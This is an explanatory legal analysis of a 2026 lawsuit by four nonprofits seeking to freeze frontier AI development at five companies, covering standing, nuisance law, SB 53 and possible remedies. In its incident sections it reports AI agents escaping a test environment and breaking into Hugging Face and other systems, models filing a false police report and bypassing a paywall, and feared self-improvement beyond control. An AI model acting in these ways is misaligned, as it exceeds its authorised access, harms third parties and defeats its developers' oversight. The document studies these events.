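# The 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI, compared with tobacco, climate and social media litigation

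## The lawsuit against five AI developers

*Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* is a civil lawsuit over the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Four American nonprofits filed it on 12 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of SpaceX. The plaintiffs want a judge to bar all five from developing or releasing systems more capable than the best they had on that day. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a broadly worded statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

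The 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI is one of many attempts to change an industry through the courts. Smokers and then state governments sued cigarette makers. Cities and counties sued the makers of guns, lead paint and opioids, and later oil companies and social media platforms. Most of those plaintiffs wanted money or a change in how a company sold an existing product. Plaintiffs have much more rarely asked a court to stop a group of companies from developing the next version of their product, so it is hard to know how far the older cases apply.

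A lawsuit like this starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs (those suing) set out what they believe the defendants did, which law that broke and what the court should do about it. These are allegations that the court has yet to rule on. Plaintiffs commonly ask for damages, which is money to make up for a loss, or for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. The textbook example is a factory whose waste pollutes a town's water. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can sue on behalf of the state and its public. Attorneys general brought many of the best-known suits against industries, but none is a plaintiff in this one.

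### The parties and their lawyers

The best-known of the four plaintiffs is Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Heat Initiative campaigns on children's safety online. The Alliance for Secure AI is the trading name of Future Tech Insights Inc., a nonprofit corporation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund is the first plaintiff named on the case. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story by Ali Swenson and the first report of the filing, described the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. All four told the court that the threat from the defendants' models had forced them to divert resources from other planned work. That claim matters because a private plaintiff under the UCL has to show a loss of its own.

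Three sets of lawyers signed the front page of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads them. He now represents private clients through his own firm, Platkin LLP, in Newark, and needs the court's permission to appear because he is not a member of the California bar. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, a Los Angeles firm, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group in Washington, are licensed in California.

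On the other side are five companies but seven legal entities. Anthropic PBC, Google LLC and Meta Platforms, Inc. each appear once. The plaintiffs sued OpenAI twice over, as OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and as the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. They did the same with SpaceX's AI division, which appears as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. ("PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders.)

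An injunction binds only the parties to the case and those acting with them, so a freeze would not stop other developers, including those in China. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as its reason for not regulating AI on a large scale, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The defendants will probably cite competition with China too.

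### What the plaintiffs call unlawful

The plaintiffs single out five business practices as unlawful. In the summary that a small news site gave in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they are:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence;
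3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computer systems;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs define AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that.

These allegations differ in kind. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime, whoever a court might hold responsible when software does it. The first two items are research programmes that the companies pursue openly. Congress has passed no law against building AGI, so to call it unlawful the plaintiffs need an older, more general rule, and they rely on public nuisance. ABC News reported that they allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Both phrases track California's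 statutory definition of a nuisance, which covers things injurious to health and obstructions to the free use of property. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs base this claim on both past incidents and the potential for future harm.

From there, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs argue for a freeze roughly as follows. Modern AI developers train their systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and the plaintiffs describe the results as black boxes that the companies do not fully understand. A company that does not understand a system cannot reliably control it, and some systems have already acted against their developers' intentions. Each gain in capability raises the damage that the next failure could do, and the plaintiffs say that today's frontier systems "are the least capable they will ever be". They argue that the companies will not stop on their own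 because competition pushes each of them towards more capable AI, so a court must stop them all. They add that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, or regulate itself while making things this dangerous.

The inference from not understanding a system to not controlling it is open to dispute. Hetzscholdt (2026) objects in his newsletter analysis of the suit, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, that the two are related but not the same. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a medicine will behave, yet society permits both because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks. He would ask whether the available controls are adequate, given how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

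Hetzscholdt's comparison with drug regulation helps the plaintiffs in one way, because a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine and no federal agency has that power over AI models. But it also suggests a milder remedy than theirs, since drug regulators require trials but don't forbid companies to look for stronger drugs. Someone could accept everything the plaintiffs allege about weak controls and still conclude that the right response is compulsory testing. Hetzscholdt ends up close to this position. He finds the evidence of control problems substantial and the case for the particular injunction "considerably more difficult".

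### The two orders

The plaintiffs ask for two court orders. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), one would forbid each defendant to build or release anything more capable than its own most capable system on the date of the complaint. The other would bar the defendants from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development towards more capable ones. The plaintiffs titled the document a complaint for injunctive relief and do not seek damages, which the UCL does not offer private plaintiffs.

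The first order would still let a company release a new model, such as a cheaper or safer version, as long as it was no more capable than what the company already had. Headlines about a ban on "new models" therefore overstate it. The limit would differ for each defendant because it depends on that company's own best system. If a judge granted the order as requested, whichever company was ahead on 12 November would stay ahead, and Meta, for example, could not build a system to match a better one that a rival was already selling.

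A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. AI systems improve unevenly, so the judge might have to rule on whether a new model breaches the order if it writes better code than its predecessor but does no better, or even slightly worse, at something else. Companies can also make an existing model do more without further training, by giving it better tools or more computing time for each question. And because AI companies hold models for months before releasing them, the judge would need to settle whether a company's "most capable system" on the filing date is the best one it had on sale or the best one in its laboratory. If it is the best one in the laboratory, the company could release a model next spring that the public has never seen and still comply.

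The second order probably matters most as a fallback, since a freeze on developing more capable systems already seems to stop a company from having an AI develop them. A judge unwilling to order the full freeze might still think it reasonable to keep people in charge of the research. The order also addresses a fear the plaintiffs set out early in the complaint, that AI will soon begin to improve itself without human intervention, in a runaway process that leaves it enormously powerful and beyond anyone's control. A court would find it hard to decide what "autonomously" covers. An engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug is presumably still directing the research, but it is a much closer call when the engineer gives a team of AI agents a goal on Friday and reads the results on Monday. Everyday practice lies somewhere between these two examples.

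Neither the EconoTimes account nor Hetzscholdt's mentions an expiry date, or a safety standard that a company could meet to get the freeze lifted. By contrast, Florida's September request, in its own case against OpenAI, was for a bar on new models developed without outside oversight. Courts can modify or dissolve an injunction when circumstances change, so an order without an end date need not be permanent, but the companies would have to go back to the judge to get it changed.

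### The incidents of 2026

The plaintiffs support these claims with two kinds of evidence. The more concrete is a series of events in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, did things nobody had authorised.

The most serious event on the plaintiffs' list took place in July, when hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models got out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a fuller account in a separate suit against OpenAI, filed in the same court days after the nonprofits' suit. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and describes the models as experimental versions from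 which OpenAI had deliberately left out the safeguards it builds into its public products. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta's complaint also consists of allegations, but the evidence for the break-in does not depend on it. Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its findings, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, investigated parts of it. It is therefore reasonable to treat the break-in as an established fact.

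The nonprofits and the state disagree about what the attack proves. The nonprofits see it as a sign that developers have no reliable way to control such systems. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He dismisses talk of rogue machines as "science fiction fantasies". If he is right, a more careful company could have prevented the attack, and the natural remedy is to make companies more careful. The nonprofits could answer that OpenAI had every reason to be careful and still found out only when the victim called or emailed. But a defence lawyer arguing against a freeze would much prefer Bonta's account of what happened in July to theirs.

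The other incidents named at the start of the complaint are smaller. Agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The plaintiffs cite press reports that attribute both to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around vote count data from the state of Georgia. The plaintiffs also point to reports that several of the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous attacks and similar "loss of control" events. The last figure is a press count of events under investigation, and investigators may conclude that an event was trivial or that a person was behind it.

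Bot Mutiny, relying on reports by other outlets, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It also reported that the European Union's AI Office had sent information requests to both companies.

Every incident that the plaintiffs describe individually in their opening paragraph involves OpenAI or Anthropic. None involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, possibly because OpenAI and Anthropic looked harder for incidents or disclosed more of them. If a court froze frontier AI development at all five companies on this evidence, it would still be stopping Google, Meta and SpaceX largely because of what they are trying to build and what their leaders have said about it.

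### The companies' own warnings

Those statements are the plaintiffs' second kind of evidence, and the more unusual one. In most suits against an industry, the plaintiffs have to search for proof that the company knew its product was dangerous, but these executives had been saying so in interviews for years. According to Mary Cunningham's CBS News article *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the central accusation is that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity.

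Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote a leader or a publication from each of the five developers. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has compared AI development to summoning a demon. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was milder, acknowledging concerns about misuse and about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence.

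There is no real doubt that these people made these statements, but the statements vary a good deal as evidence of danger. Altman's remark dates from before the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, and its second half makes it sound at least partly like a joke. Amodei's 25 percent is more recent and more deliberate, but "really, really badly" covers many outcomes short of extinction, and according to ABC News he put the chance that things go well at three in four. His statement does not fully support the plaintiffs' claim that the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to and including the death of every human being.

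The most useful item may be Anthropic's registration statement, the document that a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic amended it on 10 November, two days before the suit, and the plaintiffs quote it as warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. A company is legally liable to investors for what it puts in such a filing, so the warning is harder to dismiss as a figure of speech. But Anthropic's lawyers will presumably point out that the same liability gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, however remote, because investors sue over omitted risks.

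Another limit of all the warnings is that they show only what the speakers believed, or at least were willing to say, about systems that mostly did not exist yet. Whether a particular future model would be dangerous is a question for experts, and each side would bring its own if the case ever reached trial.

### Responses and status

Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. None of the five immediately responded to the Associated Press. On the plaintiffs' side, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI, told the press that executives had warned of catastrophe while continuing the work, and that by their own admission they "cannot reliably control" the technology.

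Some of the defendants' arguments can be guessed from their earlier conduct. Several AI chief executives have voiced support for slowing development so that safety work can catch up. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to EconoTimes, the accord asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks while they train and deploy models. The two companies can cite it as a sign that oversight is already under way, but the plaintiffs can respond that, as EconoTimes also reports, it has no mandatory timeline and no sanction.

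Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse four of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. An executive who wanted a slowdown would therefore have some reason to prefer a court order to an agreement with competitors, though nothing suggests that any of the five companies would welcome the freeze sought here.

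As of 13 November, the day after the filing, no court had ruled on any of the allegations and no defendant had filed a response. California gives a defendant 30 days from formal delivery of the complaint to answer it or challenge it as legally inadequate, and in a case this size the two sides often agree to extend that deadline.

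## How the claim must pass through a California court

Most of the hard questions in this case come up before anyone testifies. In California, a company that thinks a claim has no legal basis usually files a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss the case because the claim would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. The judge would therefore assume that the July break-in and the executives' warnings happened as alleged. The parties would dispute whether the Unfair Competition Law lets these four groups sue over them, and whether it lets a court order a freeze.

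Lawyers have published little about the suit so far, and what there is leans sceptical. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, a legal news article published before the filing, asked whether anyone can sue to prevent a disaster that AI executives think possible. Its headline gave the attorneys' answer as "not so fast". Hetzscholdt's main doubt about the injunction is whether the law allows a court to "suspend an entire category of technological development".

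A judge would decide all of this without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that neither side has a right to a jury in a UCL case because the remedies are equitable, a type that judges traditionally granted by weighing fairness case by case. That probably helps the companies, because jurors might overlook a gap in the legal theory if they fear extinction, while a judge has to give reasons and expects an appeal.

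### Leaving for federal court

The companies may first try to move the case from state court in San Francisco to federal court, a step called removal. Removal normally works only if the plaintiffs could have filed in federal court themselves. A case can qualify if the two sides come from different states, but a defendant cannot remove on that ground in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. A case can also qualify if the claim depends on federal law. Here the plaintiffs chose a state statute, and even a strong federal defence does not turn a state claim into a federal one. The companies would have a better argument for removal if the plaintiffs relied on the federal anti-hacking statute to show that autonomous break-ins are unlawful. Even then, a federal judge might well send the case back, because California's computer crime law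 could support the same allegation.

If the companies did get the case into federal court, they would run into the problem of standing, the right to bring a particular claim. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court order would probably relieve. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion pill mifepristone by doctors and medical groups who opposed abortion. It wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against what it opposes. The four nonprofits say they diverted resources to deal with AI, which sounds a lot like the spending the Court described.

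But removal would mainly give the companies a delay. If a federal judge finds no standing in a removed case, Congress requires the judge to return it to state court rather than dismiss it. The side that wants federal court must also show that the case belongs there, so the companies would need to argue that the nonprofits have suffered a real injury, and soon afterward argue that they have not.

Federal courts apply a rule that helps defendants. In a filing reproduced in HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case* (2023), OpenAI told a federal court in California that a UCL claim fails unless the plaintiff shows that ordinary legal remedies, chiefly money, would be inadequate. OpenAI argued that this rule was enough on its own to defeat the claim in that case. The rule would help OpenAI less here, because damages could not make up for the loss of human control over AI.

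### Who may sue under the UCL

Until 2004 anyone, injured or not, could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. Some businesses and lawyers complained that attorneys with no injured client were using the law to file frivolous suits against small firms. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which limits private claims to people and organisations that have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge. A membership group can no longer rely on its members' losses and must show a loss of its own.

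The plaintiffs answer with a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court, *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023). The case concerned a health insurer that was pressing its network doctors to stop referring patients outside the network. The doctors' association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for members, dealing with the insurer on doctors' behalf and asking two state regulators to act. Two lower courts held that this was not a loss of money or property, but the Supreme Court held that it could be. The court reasoned that an organisation has finite resources, so time spent on a new threat is taken from other work, and that time is worth money even if salaries stay the same. The loss can be small, as long as it is more than trivial.

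Evans required the group to have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and to have spent the resources responding to a perceived threat to that mission. Time spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers for decades, so it should have little trouble meeting the first condition. EconoTimes reported that the complaint also describes how Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to AI risks. The companies can argue that a group that exists to campaign about AI spent those resources on its ordinary business and so lost nothing. The lower court in the Aetna case accepted a similar argument about the doctors' association, but Evans rejected it. It seems enough that a group dropped one useful project to take up another.

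The companies have a better argument about cause. According to ABC News, the plaintiffs say they diverted resources because of harms that *each* company's models threaten. But the incidents they describe individually in their opening all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so a lawyer for Meta will ask which hours of staff time Meta caused. In discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify, the companies could search time sheets for work that was really preparation for the suit. Aetna tried something similar. One association employee knew of no database that tracked such spending, and another said the group was still working out the cost. Evans nonetheless found the general counsel's later estimate sufficient to let the case continue.

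A change in federal law after the Aetna decision gives the companies another argument against standing. Evans drew on federal decisions going back to *Havens Realty* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a fair-housing group to sue over a drain on its resources. Proposition 64 also declared an intent to follow the federal Constitution's injury requirement. The US Supreme Court narrowed *Havens* in the mifepristone case a year after Evans wrote, and the companies can argue that California's rule should narrow with it. They would have to make that argument to the state's highest court, because a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the Aetna decision. Evans also held that Proposition 64 did not adopt the federal requirement that a court order be able to relieve the injury. The companies therefore cannot defeat standing in state court by pointing to rivals in China, though the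 point will come up again when the judge considers the remedy.

If all four groups failed on standing, the California Attorney General could still bring the claim. His complaint against the carmaker in *People v. Hyundai* sets out the state's power under the UCL to seek an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. He need not have suffered a loss himself, and he can also seek civil penalties. The words "proposes to engage" matter to the nonprofits too, because most of what they want to stop has not happened yet.

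### The "unlawful" claim and public nuisance

A UCL plaintiff needs to show only that a practice is either unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. The leading explanation is the California Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.*, under which the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and lets people sue over them under the UCL itself. The freeze plaintiffs want to borrow public nuisance law.

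Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance, and the plaintiffs echo that definition when they allege harm to health and interference with property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. Under section 3493, a private person may sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise".

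Section 3493 is a serious obstacle because courts usually read it to require a harm different in kind from the public's, and the risk of human extinction falls on everyone about equally. The nonprofits could claim their diverted staff time as the special injury, but many people spend money responding to a public nuisance, and a judge might treat that spending as part of the general harm.

The plaintiffs' better answer is that they are suing under the UCL, not the nuisance sections. California courts have long allowed UCL plaintiffs to borrow laws they could not enforce directly, and Janet Mangini's suit over cigarette advertising took this approach in the 1990s. On this view, section 3493 controls who may bring a nuisance action but does not make the nuisance lawful. The Penal Code also supports their argument, because it makes maintaining a public nuisance a misdemeanour.

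The companies will cite *Cel-Tech* too. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff may not "plead around" an absolute bar to a claim by calling it unfair competition, and "but not otherwise" reads like a bar. The plaintiffs probably have the slightly stronger argument, because the court also distinguished between failing to allow an action and actually barring one. But the question is close, and if they lose it, they will have to borrow another law or rely on unfairness instead.

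The plaintiffs would still have to prove a nuisance. California courts have reached different results on whether a manufacturer is liable for what other people do with its product, in *ConAgra* (2017) on lead paint and the *Firearm Cases* (2005) on guns. In the July break-in, though, OpenAI was running its own agents on its own test, with no customer involved. That makes it easier to hold OpenAI responsible than a gunmaker whose customer commits a robbery.

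The plaintiffs will have difficulty justifying a freeze with that incident. Of the five practices they list, they can cite recent events for deploying systems that hack and systems that escape control. For recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of AGI, the evidence of interference with public health or property is mainly forecasts. A judge could accept that the break-in was part of a public nuisance and order OpenAI to secure its testing, without finding that making its next model better at mathematics is also a nuisance.

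### The "unfair" claim

*Cel-Tech* also allows a court to find a practice unfair even though no other law forbids it. Before that decision, the word "unfair" had "offered seemingly limitless vistas to plaintiffs lawyers", as Kramer (1999) wrote in a local bar association's magazine. The court narrowed it, at least in suits between business rivals, to conduct that threatens an early-stage antitrust violation, offends the policy of the antitrust laws or otherwise significantly harms competition. That test does not fit these plaintiffs' case, because they complain that the companies compete too hard, and a freeze would keep the market's current leaders in place.

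The court left open what "unfair" means when consumers or public-interest groups sue, and appeals courts have used at least three tests since. Some judges weigh the harm to victims against the defendant's reasons for the practice. Others require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation. A third group follows the Federal Trade Commission's approach and considers whether an injury is substantial, whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. The California Supreme Court noted the disagreement in *Nationwide Biweekly* but did not settle it.

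The choice of test could matter a lot. The plaintiffs do well on the avoidability part of the federal test, because a bystander cannot avoid an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's records. They do worse on benefits, because the companies can point to a billion users and a growing list of scientific results. The test that requires a link to a statute might be the best for them, because California has a statute about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, though the companies will say that the same statute protects them.

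### Whether SB 53 gives the companies a safe harbour

That statute is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also release information about each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

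The companies can invoke the safe harbour rule from *Cel-Tech*. Under that rule, a court may not use the UCL to override the legislature if it has permitted certain conduct, or has considered a situation and concluded that nobody should be able to sue over it. The companies can argue that legislators considered the dangers the plaintiffs describe and chose disclosure over prohibition. They can also point to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. It would have forbidden the release of certain models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

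The argument is weak because the California Supreme Court requires another provision to "actually bar" the claim or clearly permit the conduct. In the court's example, the statute that defines robbery does not make murder lawful merely because it does not prohibit murder. SB 53 requires a company to report an incident in which its model hacks someone, and it would be strange to read that as permission to let the model do so. The statute's disclosure rules do not clearly authorise a company to build AGI, and a vetoed bill cannot permit anything because it is not law. The plaintiffs should win this point. Their case is weaker if they try to enforce the disclosure rules themselves, because the legislature gave that job to the attorney general.

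Published federal policy offers the companies even less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment and authorises nothing. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* describes a suit to obtain an unpublished federal framework that covers how the administration will decide which models to approve for release. If an agency with legal authority had approved a model, its developer could argue that federal law overrides a state court's order against it. But a company can hardly ask a judge to defer to rules that neither the judge nor the plaintiffs can read, so relying on this framework would probably mean disclosing at least part of it.

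### Whether a judge should decide at all

Even if the claim gets this far, the companies can ask the judge to decline it, because UCL remedies are discretionary and California courts sometimes abstain from cases that would require them to decide complex policy questions. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a health plan paid a doctors' organisation a flat fee per patient to arrange care. The organisation went bankrupt, and a hospital district that had lost money called the arrangement unfair. The appeals court abstained because a ruling would have required it to decide how the managed-care industry should spread its financial risks, which it considered a job for lawmakers.

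*Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007) is closer to the freeze suit in one respect. The plaintiffs alleged that nursing homes were giving patients less than the statutory minimum of 3.2 nursing hours per day. The court declined to order compliance even though the standard was numerical, because a judge would have had to classify facilities and staff hours and keep monitoring them, which was the job of a state health department.

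A freeze would require much more court supervision than a count of nursing hours, and no statute sets a number to enforce. The companies will also argue that whether the United States should stop improving AI is plainly a policy question. Congress and the states are debating it now.

The plaintiffs can reply that an agency was ready to act in *Alvarado* but none is here. Under SB 53 the state's emergency office receives incident reports, but it can't halt a training run. The plaintiffs can also cite *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), in which an appeals court revived a UCL case over autism treatment because the trial judge could decide it by interpreting a statute and a contract, which is ordinary judicial work. They would like their case to look similar because whether autonomous hacking violates the law is also a routine legal question.

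That works for the narrow claims about incidents but much less well for the freeze, and the plaintiffs' answer to the safe-harbour defence weakens their position further. To defeat that defence, they have to argue that the legislature has not decided whether companies may build ever more capable AI. A judge could agree and conclude that the legislature should decide it. Abstention may be the easiest way for a cautious judge to end the case, since it requires no finding that AI is safe and creates no new nuisance law.

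### Free speech and other states' commerce

Constitutional defences could allow the companies to take the case from San Francisco to the US Supreme Court. Under the First Amendment, they can argue that engineers express ideas in code, that people have a right to receive a model's output as speech, and that an order forbidding both in advance is a prior restraint, the limit on speech that American judges distrust most. The plaintiffs will say that the order targets what a system can do, not any message. A court can stop a company from running software that breaks into databases, even though that software is also written in code. The distinction between function and message is harder to apply to future research, particularly if "develop" includes writing and sharing the research.

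Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a pending case in which SpaceX's AI business uses this argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company says that being forced to publish the summary violates its right to free speech, and legal experts worry that a win could undo transparency laws across the country. A federal district court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer signed the freeze complaint, filed a brief on California's side with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The freeze suit differs because it would stop companies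 from building something, not just make them disclose something. California state judges also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the Constitution, though they would read its decision with care.

The companies may also argue that California is regulating the whole country. The Constitution limits state measures that burden interstate commerce, and a freeze would affect data centres in other states and customers everywhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court weakened this argument by letting California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But a sales ban in California is much milder than an order restricting what engineers do in Tennessee, where SpaceX's AI business trains models. The companies could also cite *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), in which California's highest court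 declined to apply the UCL to employees' work in other states. SpaceX could use that decision more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose leaders make their main decisions in San Francisco.

The federal government might intervene in the case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. The firm also refers to a presidential order aimed at overriding state AI laws with federal law. A president can do that only with the support of a valid statute or some other source of federal law, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law overriding state rules on frontier AI. Even so, a judge would notice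 if the Justice Department argued that the freeze threatened national security.

### Weighing the harms

A plaintiff who proves a UCL violation does not automatically get the injunction it wants. The statute lets a court make the orders *necessary* to prevent the unlawful practice, and a freeze is hard to justify under that standard. If the violation is hacking during tests, isolated test systems and outside inspectors may be enough. The plaintiffs need to show that no such measure would work, so their request for a freeze relies heavily on their claim that developers have no reliable method of control.

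The plaintiffs would face a version of this problem early on if they asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is still being decided. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision in the meantime. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on the other. The plaintiffs have an argument on the second factor that few litigants can make. Wrongly refusing a freeze may be a mistake that is impossible to correct, while wrongly granting one would cost five companies revenue and make the public wait for better products.

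But that reasoning would justify stopping almost anything, if someone could describe a bad enough outcome. A judge will want evidence of how likely the disaster is during the two or three years a case like this might take, and evidence that the order would make it less likely. The companies' argument about rivals is strong on the second point, because a freeze could make the world more dangerous if the developers outside the order, in China or at home, are less careful than the five inside it. The plaintiffs might answer that slowing the defendants would slow everyone somewhat, since the defendants are ahead and others learn from what they release. That prediction about the industry is plausible, but the plaintiffs would have the burden of proving it.

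Customers would have their own complaints about a freeze. In June 2026 a federal export directive forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that a legal-technology company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A freeze would do less damage than the shutdown did, because it would leave existing models running. A company that had planned around a better model would still lose something, but it would have a harder time calling the loss an emergency.

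The best evidence that an AI company can withstand a pause may come from OpenAI. Claims Journal reported that, after Florida's request for outside oversight, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers can use this to argue that an order is unnecessary, while the plaintiffs can argue that stopping did not ruin the company and that it could restart whenever it liked. The same spokesperson said that AI policies should cover the whole industry and "not just one company", which the nonprofits could cite because they sued five.

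The cost of a bond could decide the matter before any of these issues does. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction normally has to require the plaintiff to post a bond or similar security, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was planning to sell up to $64.35 billion of shares the week after the suit. If an injunction caused losses on that scale, most nonprofits couldn't afford a bond for even a tiny fraction of them. The judge has some discretion over the amount and can make exceptions for plaintiffs who can't afford it. State officials are exempt, which is another reason the same request would be easier for an attorney general to make.

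### What "more capable" would mean in practice

A judge also has to write an order clear enough that the companies know what would put them in contempt, which is difficult. Suppose a company's best model on the filing date is Alder, and the company wants to release a successor, Birch. An independent tester scores Birch ten points above Alder on an overall index that combines many tests. But when the models can't answer a question correctly, Birch gives a made-up answer 12 percent of the time and Alder only 4 percent. The order would have to make clear whether the company could release Birch.

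On the overall score, it would. The company could object that the score depends on one tester's choice of tests, and that a model three times as likely to bluff is worse at something users care about. The objection isn't very convincing, because bluffing is a fault in how a model uses its abilities. A system that gains ten points and also becomes more likely to bluff when it doesn't know the answer seems to be an example of what the plaintiffs are complaining about. A judge would probably find a breach.

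If Birch were instead the baseline, the company might want to release Alder because it is better at admitting what it doesn't know. An order that treated any improvement on any test as "more capable" would bar Alder too. The company could not replace either model with the other, and the order would block a change that makes AI safer. If the order counted only the overall score, it would allow Alder, but it would also allow a specialised hacking system that does badly on everything else.

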